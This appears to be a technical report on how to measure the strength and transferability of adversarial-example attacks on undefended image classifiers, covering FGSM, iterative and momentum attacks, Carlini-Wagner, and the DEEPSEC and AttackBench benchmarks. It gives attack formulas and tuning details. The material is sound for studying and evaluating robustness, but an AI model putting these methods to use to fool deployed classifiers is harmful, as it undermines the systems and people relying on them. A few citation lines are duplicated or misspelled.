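# Measuring the aggressiveness and transferability of adversarial examples against unprotected models

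## What is measured, and on which models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is a pattern of small changes to pixel values, often too faint for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrated this on GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Shifting the pixel values by one brightness level of an 8-bit image changed the label GoogLeNet assigned.

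To build an adversarial example, an attacker usually needs a model whose inner workings they can inspect, called the surrogate. The victim is the model that later receives the finished images. Aggressiveness is the strength of the attack against the surrogate, and transferability is how often the same images also fool a victim that was not used to build them. Terms vary between papers. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses "target model" for the victim, which is easy to confuse with the separate concept of a "targeted" attack.

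Researchers discovered transfer at the same time as adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, working largely with small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They built minimally distorted images that fooled one network every time. A network of the same design, trained on the other half of the data, mislabelled only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they increased the distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the second network's error rate rose from 5.9% to 43%. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed transfer between different kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression and decision trees. They also used transfer to attack commercial services, where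 models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of their images. Later that year, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer on five large ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. By their own subjective count, 57% of the targeted images built on a single network received labels unrelated to the true content.

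### Knowledge, goal and allowed change

An attack's success rate means little unless the evaluator states what the attacker knows, what counts as success and how far the image may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls these assumptions the threat model. The paper was written for people who test defences, but comparing attacks requires the same three decisions.

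An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box access, which includes its architecture and weights, to black-box access, which includes at most its answers. In a transfer test, the attacker knows everything about the surrogate but nothing about the victim, and cannot even send it trial images. Papernot and colleagues had more access in their attack on Amazon and Google, because they first sent each service 800 queries and trained their surrogate on the answers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. A test that pairs a surrogate with a victim of identical design is closer to that setting, even if the paper labels it differently.

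An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if only a label chosen beforehand does. Targeted examples transfer much less often. Liu and colleagues took 100 images that all five of their networks labelled correctly and attacked each network in turn by numerical optimisation. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted images also fooled another network, but the other network gave the chosen label for at most 4% of the targeted images.

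The allowed change is the perturbation budget, written ε. For a clean image $x$ and an altered image $x'$, the usual rule is

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

where the L∞ norm on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 16/255 lets every value move up or down by 16 levels out of 255. Some authors write the same budget as ε = 16, and on MNIST Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, about 64 levels, on the ground that the digits are almost purely black and white and stay readable. Other authors limit a different quantity. The single-network images of Liu and colleagues had a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels on average, and since a root mean square cannot exceed the largest change, those images cannot all fit inside a 16/255 budget. Their rates therefore do not belong beside rates measured at 16/255. How visible a perturbation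 is to a person is yet another matter, for which there are perceptual metrics.

### Three attacks that follow the gradient

Let $J(x, y)$ be the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the model's weights. The loss is large when the model gives the true label $y$ a low probability. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases, so the attack can use it to choose which way to change each pixel.

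The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget. The method is motivated by a linear model with weights $w$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes that model's output by $w^\top\eta$, and the largest change within the budget comes from $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the output changes by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though the budget is fixed. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. For logistic regression, FGSM is the exact worst case within the budget. In a test from the paper that introduced FGSM, the error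 of a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and the gradient at $x$ can be a poor guide to what happens a full ε away. The iterative version, I-FGSM, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give it as

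$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\big)\Big\},$$

where α is the step size and Clip pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. With ε = 16/255, ten steps and α = 1.6/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout ends exactly at the limit (unless it runs into pure black or white first), and a pixel whose sign flips along the way ends short of it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Gu and colleagues credit to Madry and colleagues, has the same update rule. Many implementations of PGD start from a random point inside the budget instead of the clean image.

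The momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

The total starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. At μ = 0 nothing carries over, and the attack is the same as I-FGSM. At μ = 1 every gradient since the start counts equally. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) before adding it gives all the gradients the same overall size, so a step where the loss is steep doesn't dominate the total. A direction that recurs from step to step builds up, while one that appears once and then reverses mostly cancels. Ten steps take ten gradient computations with or without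 momentum, while FGSM takes one.

All three attacks have targeted forms. In these, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

### Why the models have no defence

An unprotected model is a classifier trained in the standard way, without adversarial training (mixing adversarial examples into the training data) and without any step that cleans inputs or screens them for tampering. Attacks are easiest to compare on such models because no defence can be the reason an attack fails. Some defences distort the gradients that an attack relies on, an effect known as gradient masking, so a strong attack can score badly against a defended model that a slightly different attack would break. Carlini and colleagues conclude that existing attacks at their default settings are not enough to test a defence, and that the evaluator has to adapt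 the attack to the defence.

For the same reason, a score on unprotected models does not measure how well an attack works on defended ones. Experiments by Kurakin and colleagues with Inception v3, an ImageNet network, give a sense of how large the difference can be. They trained one copy normally and one on single-step adversarial examples, then attacked both with ε = 8 on the 255-level scale, pushing each image towards the label the network had rated least likely.

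| Accuracy that remains at ε = 8 | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |

From the left-hand column nobody could have predicted the 74.5%. Nor would the 74.5% have warned anyone of the 3.0% beneath it.

Defences can also change which attack looks better. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evaluates more than a hundred published attacks under common settings and reports results for standardly trained and defended victims separately. On the unprotected network VGG-16, MI-FGSM ties at 57.9% with TIM, an attack that smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts slightly. On DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification,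 TIM scores 32.3% and MI-FGSM 13.3%. An adversarially trained victim in the same benchmark instead shrinks MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, from 21.4 points on VGG-16 to 0.9.

The surrogate has to be unprotected too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) *Defense That Attacks* (2025)

 covers 36 adversarially trained models, convolutional networks and vision transformers alike, and finds that examples built on them transfer significantly better than examples built on standard ones. An attack that one team ran on a hardened surrogate would collect credit that belongs to the surrogate.

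### Aggressiveness and transferability come apart

"Aggressiveness" has no settled meaning, whereas "transferability" does, even if the formulas for scoring it differ. Kurakin and colleagues speak of "more harmful" examples, Papernot and colleagues report a misclassification rate, and Guo and colleagues use "potent" for attacks with white-box access. Their survey also remarks that people generally consider highly transferable attacks "more powerful", which conflates the two properties. This report's working definition of aggressiveness is how strongly an attack defeats the model it was built on, for a given perturbation budget. The definition includes a budget because an attacker who may change the image without limit can defeat any classifier by replacing the picture.

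The benchmark of Wang and colleagues shows why the separation is useful. They built untargeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style images on a ResNet-50 surrogate, with ε = 16/255 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each model mislabelled. Its last column is the unweighted mean of the rates for the seven unprotected victims. The bottom row is MEF, a recent attack that searches for regions where the loss stays high around the adversarial image.

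| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mean of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 86.7% |

I-FGSM scores 50 points higher than FGSM on the surrogate, but 18 points lower on VGG-16 and lower on each of the other six unprotected victims. Someone who chose a transfer attack by white-box score would therefore pick the wrong one, and transfer scores alone would badly understate how strong I-FGSM is in the white-box setting.

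In the table, FGSM appears to do better on VGG-16 than on the network used to build its adversarial examples, but part of the 54.6% success rate on VGG-16 may be ordinary error. The success rate counts every adversarial image that the victim mislabels, including any that VGG-16 would have mislabeled without an attack. This does not affect the comparison between attacks, because they are all tested on the same victim and images.

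Wang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of I-FGSM to overfitting, in which the small steps adapt the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks do not share. Earlier geometric work by Liu and colleagues makes this plausible. They found that the gradients of their five networks pointed in almost unrelated directions for most images, although the decision boundaries around the correct label lined up well in the example they plotted. In that example, VGG-16 also had a small hole inside the region of the correct label where it misclassified the image, and the other networks had no such hole. An adversarial example that falls in the hole fools only VGG-16. This is a single image, so it illustrates the explanation more than it proves it.

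In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones, and concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unseen model. The I-FGSM row is consistent with their finding, but their conclusion no longer holds, because MI-FGSM also takes many steps and transfers better than FGSM to all seven unprotected victim models.

The first column is also a weak guide because white-box scores near 100% leave no room to separate attacks. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and MEF score within 0.6 points of one another on the surrogate, but range from 36.5% to 95.3% on VGG-16. The overall average that Wang and colleagues report for each attack does not help either, because it pools the surrogate, the seven unprotected victims and five defences. FGSM leads I-FGSM by only 2.6 points on that average (30.3% to 27.7%), but by 8.9 points over the unprotected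 victims alone. Most of the difference between these leads comes from including I-FGSM's 99.6% on the surrogate, a measure of aggressiveness, in an average meant to describe transfer.

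## Measuring how strongly an attack defeats the model it was built on

I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and MEF all have success rates near 100% on their surrogate at ε = 16/255. To find which is the most aggressive, an evaluator has to lower the budget until some attacks fail, or find the smallest change that fools the model on each image. The model's confidence in its wrong answers adds some information but is easy to misread.

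### Success at a budget, and the smallest change that works

Some attacks, I-FGSM among them, take a budget and try to cause the largest error within it. Others look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label at all. Evaluators usually report a success rate for a fixed-budget attack and a mean or median perturbation size for a minimum-perturbation attack, which leaves no direct way to compare the two. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, put both on one scale by recording $d_x$, the size of the perturbation with which the attack succeeds on image $x$. The success rate at any budget is then

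$$\mathrm{ASR}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[d_x \le \epsilon],$$

where $D$ is the set of test images and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Plotting this for every ε gives the success-against-budget curve. The median $d_x$ is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack has $d_x = 0$, so the curve starts at the model's ordinary error rate.

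Suppose we run two attacks, A and B, against the same model on ten images that it labels correctly. The invented figures below are the smallest L∞ budgets, in brightness levels out of 255, at which each attack succeeds.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Attack B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

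Counting the images within each budget gives the two curves.

| Success rate at ε = | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Attack B | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

At 2/255, A leads by 50 points, and its median of 2 levels is less than half of B's 4.5. At 8/255, B is ahead because A still fails on the tenth image, and at 16/255 the attacks tie. A paper that reported a single budget could therefore conclude that A is stronger, that B is stronger, or that they are equal. Only the whole curve shows that A is stronger on most images and B is more dependable on the hardest one.

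The evaluator has to run a fixed-budget attack again at smaller budgets to produce such a curve, keeping the smallest budget that succeeds for each image. A single run isn't enough because FGSM at 16/255, for example, changes pixels by 16 levels even when a change of one level would have fooled the model. Carlini and Wagner repeated FGSM this way in 2016, and Cinà and colleagues do the same for every fixed-budget attack they test.

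Average perturbation size is misleading when an attack fails on some images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tried seven loss functions on MNIST digits, including two with the same formula. One used the model's probabilities and the other used its logits, the raw class scores from which the model computes those probabilities. When the attack had to reach whichever wrong label was hardest for each image, the probability version had a mean Euclidean distance of 2.93 and succeeded on only 18% of the images, while the logit version had a mean of 6.03 and succeeded on 100%. These means cover successes only, so the probability version's lower figure describes only the easy images. A median that counts every failure as infinitely large avoids this problem. The probability version's median would be infinite because it fails on more than half of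 the images.

On undefended ImageNet models, even the smallest successful change can be too small to distinguish one attack from another. Carlini and Wagner compared their L∞ attack with I-FGSM and FGSM by attacking Inception v3 on 1,000 images it had classified correctly. The table gives the mean L∞ change on a scale of 0 to 1, counting only images where the attack succeeded, with the success rate in brackets.

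| Attack | Any wrong label | Random chosen label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| I-FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |

One brightness level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. All three untargeted attacks need only this smallest possible change, so the first column cannot distinguish between them, just as success rates of 100% could not. Giving the attacks a harder goal does distinguish them, and so does changing the norm. Measured by Euclidean distance, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack needs an average change of 0.32, while DeepFool, an older attack that treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest decision boundary, needs 0.91.

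### How confident the error is

A success rate counts an image that barely gets a wrong label the same as one the model misclassifies with near certainty. Evaluators distinguish them by the probabilities the model assigns. A classifier computes a logit $Z_i$ for each class and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{Z_i} / \sum_j e^{Z_j}$. Evaluators can then calculate the average confidence in the predicted wrong class, the average confidence in the true class, and the margin between the two highest probabilities.

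Three invented adversarial images show why one of these numbers is not enough.

| Image | Chosen wrong class | True class | Runner-up | Margin between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 (the true class) | 0.02 |
| Q | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.32 (another wrong class) | 0.02 |
| R | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 (another wrong class) | 0.93 |

P and Q have the same narrow margin between their top two classes. A slight disturbance could return P to its correct label, but would more likely switch Q from one wrong label to another. For an untargeted attack, Q is a solid success, which shows in the model's low confidence in the true class but not in the margin. For a targeted attack, the margin is the better measure, and Q is as fragile as P because losing the chosen label counts as failure.

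Confidence scores cannot be compared directly across models. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a positive constant changes its probabilities without changing its labels. If the top class leads its only serious rival by 2 logit units, the model gives it a probability of about 88%. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises that to almost exactly 100%. Defensive distillation has this effect in practice. This defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, then removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an ordinary network's logits added up to 5.8 on average, compared with 482 for a distilled network trained with a constant of 100. The difference between an average confidence of 99% against one model and 80% against another may therefore come only from the scale of the logits. Comparing two attacks on the same model is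 safer, provided the averages cover the same images.

Even on one model, a confidence score favours some attacks because of how they are designed. I-FGSM keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, until it runs out of steps. A minimum-perturbation attack is designed to stay close to the original image, which lowers confidence, so a low score shows only that the attack worked as intended.

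### Demanding a more confident error: the parameter κ

Carlini and Wagner built a control for this into their attack. For a clean image $x$ and a chosen label $t$, their Euclidean version searches for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. Inside $f$, the difference is positive while some other class outranks $t$ and negative once $t ranks highest. The outer maximum stops $f$ from falling below −κ, so once $t$ leads by κ logit units, increasing the lead no longer lowers the objective, and the search can only improve by shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 0, the attack stops just across the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the model's label changes. Setting κ = 20 requires it to reach a point where the model rates $t$ at least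 $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as probable as any other class.

The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the attack fails to change the label. If it is too large, the misclassification term dominates the search, and the result is further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find roughly the smallest $c$ that works for each image. For 70% of images, the smallest working $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find, and for 98% the distance was within 30%.

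They then examined whether more confident errors transfer better. They trained two MNIST networks of the same design, each on half of the training data, built adversarial examples on the first with κ between 0 and 40, and tested them on the second. The share that transferred rose linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

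The experiment shows that raising κ increases transfer, but it does not establish that confidence alone is responsible. Requiring a larger lead rules out some images that would otherwise qualify, so the smallest successful change can only grow or stay the same. Images made at κ = 20 are therefore likely to be further from the originals than images made at κ = 0, and Szegedy and colleagues had found that larger distortion can raise transfer by itself. To isolate the effect of confidence, an evaluator would have to hold the size of the distortion fixed while varying κ. The near-100% figure also comes from two small networks of identical design that had learned the same ten digits, so it does not predict how well attacks transfer between unrelated ImageNet models.

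### Why stopping at the boundary spoils a transfer comparison

The κ experiment suggests that transfer rates are easy to misread when the same list of attacks is used for both measurements. For example, a surrogate's decision boundary might lie 3 brightness levels from a clean image, and the victim's 5 levels away in the same direction. An attack that stops as soon as the surrogate mislabels the image ends just past 3 levels, where the victim still labels it correctly. A second attack that moves in the same direction but uses its full budget of 16 levels crosses both boundaries and fools both models, assuming no third boundary lies beyond them. On this image, the first attack has a transfer rate of 0% and the second 100%, only because they stopped at different distances.

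Perturbation size can differ greatly between attacks. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the input to Inception v3, has 268,203 values. FGSM at 16/255 shifts almost all of them by 0.063 on a scale of 0 to 1, for a Euclidean distance of about $0.063 \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 32.5$. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack on the same network averaged 0.32, about a hundredth of that. Comparing the two attacks' transfer rates on a victim model would therefore mostly measure the difference in perturbation size.

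In a fair transfer test, both attacks must change the image by the same amount. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the evaluator can raise κ until the perturbation uses the full budget. With an iterative attack, it may be enough to switch off early stopping, which saves time by ending the run at the first wrong label. Scaling up a small perturbation until its largest pixel change equals ε is less satisfactory because, if the attack concentrated its changes in a few places, most of the image will still change far less than under FGSM.

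When measuring aggressiveness, the same mismatch instead favors attacks that stop at the boundary. An attack that always moves 16 levels from the original scores worse on distance, even if it would have succeeded just as well at 1 level. The search over smaller budgets described above corrects this. A comparison of both aggressiveness and transferability therefore needs two sets of images per attack, one with small perturbations to measure how little it takes to fool the surrogate and one with full-budget perturbations to send to the victims.

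### DEEPSEC and its ten attack metrics

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) combined many of these measures in one platform for testing attacks and defences on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The software trains a model, selects clean images at random, builds adversarial examples with 16 attacks, and scores each attack on ten metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
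|---|---|
| Misclassification ratio (MR) | Share of all adversarial images that receive a wrong label or, for a targeted attack, the chosen label |
| Average confidence of adversarial class (ACAC) | Mean probability the model gives to the wrong label it assigns |
| Average confidence of true class (ACTC) | Mean probability the model still gives to the correct label |
| Noise tolerance estimation (NTE) | Mean gap between the probability of the assigned label and the next highest probability |
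| Average $L_p$ distortion (ALD) | Mean size of the perturbation, divided by the size of the clean image in the same norm |
| Average structural similarity (ASS) | Mean of SSIM, a similarity score for image pairs |
| Perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) | Perturbation size with extra weight on changes in smooth regions, where people notice them more |
| Robustness to Gaussian blur (RGB) | Share of successful images that the model still misclassifies after blurring |
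| Robustness to image compression (RIC) | The same share after compression |
| Computation cost (CC) | Running time needed to make one adversarial image |

MR is the ordinary success rate, and ACAC, ACTC and NTE are the confidence measures from the example with images P, Q and R. The full name of NTE, noise tolerance estimation, slightly overstates what it measures. NTE is a gap in probability and involves no noise, and a wide gap does not guarantee that an image lies far from the boundary, because the probabilities may change steeply nearby. The two robustness metrics directly test whether adversarial examples survive two particular disturbances.

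All of these metrics except MR and CC are computed only on images where the attack succeeded. They therefore share the weakness of Carlini and Wagner's distance averages. An attack that succeeds on only the easiest tenth of the images may still show high confidence and low distortion. ACAC and ALD need to be reported with MR, and two attacks can be compared most clearly on images where both succeeded.

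### What Carlini found wrong with it

The strongest published criticism of the platform, Carlini's *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019), concerns its numbers more than its definitions. Carlini examined the code for four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

Carlini's first objection is that several attacks in DEEPSEC performed far below their real strength. DEEPSEC gave FGSM a success rate of 30.4% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, while his own version reached 66% on the same model. JSMA, an attack that alters a small number of pixels, scored 76% in DEEPSEC and 95% with the official code in CleverHans, a public library of attacks. For the basic iterative method (also called I-FGSM) and PGD, DEEPSEC reported 75.6% and 82.4%, where earlier work had reported 100%. A comparison based on such figures reflects how well the attacks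 were implemented as much as how strong they are.

The published rates also had no error bars. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If every attack varied that much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, and the 6.8-point gap between PGD and the basic iterative method could easily be due to chance. FGSM itself makes no random choices, so the variation probably comes from elsewhere, perhaps the random selection of images.

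Another of his examples shows how counting only selected images can reverse a ranking. Against a defended model, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC, which takes one step towards the least likely label, and 16.3% for ILLC, the many-step version. But the platform had tested the defended model only on images that fooled the original one. That left 134 of 1,000 images for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC, so LLC fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

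Two faults should have been visible in the tables. First, an attacker allowed to change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.6 succeeded less often than one allowed only 0.2. A properly run attack would do at least as well with the larger budget, because any image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. A success rate that falls as the budget grows is a sign of an error or a badly tuned attack. Second, the larger budgets allow changes that are not small. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could recover the label.

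Carlini objects to how DEEPSEC ranked defences. It averaged each defence's results over all attacks and highlighted the highest mean. A defence that keeps 90% accuracy under two attacks and 0% under a third averages 60%, better than one that keeps 50% under all three, yet any attacker who can choose the attack will reduce the first to zero. The mean also mixed attacks that work under different norms. Carlini points out that it describes an adversary who picks a norm at random, L∞ half of the time, and then picks an attack at random. By the same reasoning, a model's vulnerability is set by the best attack on each image, and an attack's strength is best judged by how close its results come to those of the best attack on each image.

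Carlini (2019) raised a related complaint in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, posted on DEEPSEC's GitHub page in February 2019. He objected that DEEPSEC's developers had built adversarial examples only on the undefended model and then replayed them against the defences. The repository's owner answered that the paper states at the outset that it considers an attacker who knows the model but is unaware of any defence. He added that nobody can prove an attack tailored to a defence is the best possible, because it depends on its designer's skill, and that users can load a defended model into the code and attack it directly. Carlini responded that the paper should then describe its findings as results about transfer wherever it generalises, including in the abstract and conclusion.

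This exchange does not address the low success rates of FGSM and the other attacks. The only update note in the README for Ling and colleagues' code describes a restructuring for readability and adaptability, and mentions no corrected results. The ten definitions remain usable, but the attack scores in the paper are a poor basis for choosing between attacks. The problem is less serious for transfer, in principle, because Carlini's advice to disregard the tables on defences does not apply when they are read as transfer results.

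### Scoring attacks against the best known result

AttackBench addresses both the problem with averages and the problem of unequal code. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' repositories. They ran them untargeted on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and ran a smaller selection on 5,000 ImageNet images.

Every implementation may use up to 2,000 passes through the model per image. Each step of a simple attack uses one forward pass to compute the model's output and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so the attack can take 1,000 steps. The benchmark counts passes rather than steps because some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings, and one of their steps may take many passes. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they used 20 rounds of search for $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or up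 to 200,000 gradient computations per image.

The software counts an attack's calls to the model, stops the attack when it reaches its limit, and keeps the closest adversarial example found. Many implementations instead return the last image they reached, which can be worse. Keeping the closest example is right for measuring aggressiveness, but those images should not be used in a transfer test, for the reasons given above.

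For each image, the benchmark then takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. These minima form an imaginary best attack, and an attack's score, its optimality, depends on how near its curve comes to the curve of that combination:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - \mathrm{Area}(\epsilon_0)}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - \mathrm{Area}^{*}(\epsilon_0)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on clean images, and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best combination leaves no image correctly classified. Area is the area under the attack's curve of remaining accuracy, from a budget of zero to $\epsilon_0$, and the starred area is the same for the best combination. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best combination at every budget, and 0 means that it did not lower accuracy at any budget up to $\epsilon_0$.

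For attacks A and B from the ten-image example, the smaller distances for each image are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 5, so $\epsilon_0$ is 6 levels. Since the model labels all ten clean images correctly, each area is the mean distance after every value above 6 is reduced to 6. The area is 2.7 for the best combination, 2.8 for A and 4.4 for B. A scores (6 − 2.8)/(6 − 2.7), or 97%, and B scores 48%. Because of the cut-off, A would have scored the same if it had never succeeded on the tenth image, where it needs 9 levels. It therefore helps that Cinà and colleagues also report the success rate with no limit on the perturbation, which should be 100% for any attack that works properly.

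The table shows some of their L∞ results on CIFAR-10, with optimality averaged over five models. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the targeted variant tries several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. BB starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves back towards the original.

| Attack and source of the code | Success with no limit | Optimality | Passes used |
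|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, original authors | 100% | 97.5% | 1,530 |
| Basic iterative method, Foolbox | 99.9% | 94.6% | 1,988 |
| APGD, ART | 94.5% | 77.5% | 1,541 |
| FGSM, several libraries | 97.6% | 62.9% | 60 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ART and AdvLib | 86.2% | 62.5% | 1,961 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 98.3% | 46.8% | 257 |
| BB, Foolbox | 42.9% | 32.0% | 941 |

The targeted variant of APGD scores highest, at 97.6%, a tenth of a point above plain APGD. FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack score almost the same, although FGSM used 60 passes and Carlini–Wagner nearly the full 2,000. This ranking applies to a limit of 2,000 passes and does not show that the two attacks are equally good in general, because a one-step attack cannot make use of the full allowance and an attack designed for tens of thousands of steps is likely to do worse under it.

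APGD appears twice in the table, with scores 20 points apart, because the two entries come from different libraries. For the L1 norm, which limits the sum of all changes, the gap on CIFAR-10 is wider, at about 91% for the original code and 26% for the version in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced this gap to a single default setting. ART starts the attack afresh five times and the original once, so ART's version uses up its passes before trying the smaller budgets. On ImageNet the original code does worse, with an L∞ score of 39.1% against 97% for the version in the library AdvLib, and the two use different loss functions. The five best L∞ attacks on ImageNet score within about two points of one another, so the choice of code for APGD made a far larger difference than the choice among the leading attacks. Carlini and Wagner saw a similar sensitivity in 2016, when the worst of their seven loss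 functions required about three times as much distortion as the best.

No attack reached 100% on the overall score, so even the strongest one misses smaller perturbations that some other attack finds. The top-ranked attacks all change their step size as they run, and nearly all high-ranking ones rescale the gradient so that its raw size does not determine the step size. The top attacks come close to the reference, but the reference is only the best result known from this pool. A new attack that found smaller perturbations would lower the others' scores.

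The optimality score for the undefended network alone measures aggressiveness against unprotected models. The overall score averages that score with those of four defended networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, an attack that matched the best known result on the undefended network but scored only 50% on each of the other four would score 60% overall, the same as an attack that scored 60% on all five.

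## Measuring how large and how visible the perturbation is

A fair transfer test requires attacks to change the image by the same amount. A shared perturbation budget does not ensure this, because it is only an upper limit, and attacks differ in how much of the budget they use and where on the image they use it. A reader can therefore learn little from a 90% transfer rate without knowing how large the changes were.

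### The L∞ and L2 norms

Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the perturbation, with one entry $\delta_i$ for each of the image's $N$ values. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest entry, while the L2 norm, or Euclidean distance, takes all of them into account:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any value, regardless of how many values change. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If perturbation A changes every value by 16 levels and perturbation B changes only one value by 16 levels, both have an L∞ norm of 16 and fit a 16/255 budget. However, the L2 norm of A is $16 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6{,}208$ levels, about 388 times the L2 norm of B, which is 16. Petrov and Hospedales (2019) criticise L∞ in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* because it counts distorting one pixel by 100 levels the same as distorting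 all of them by 100.

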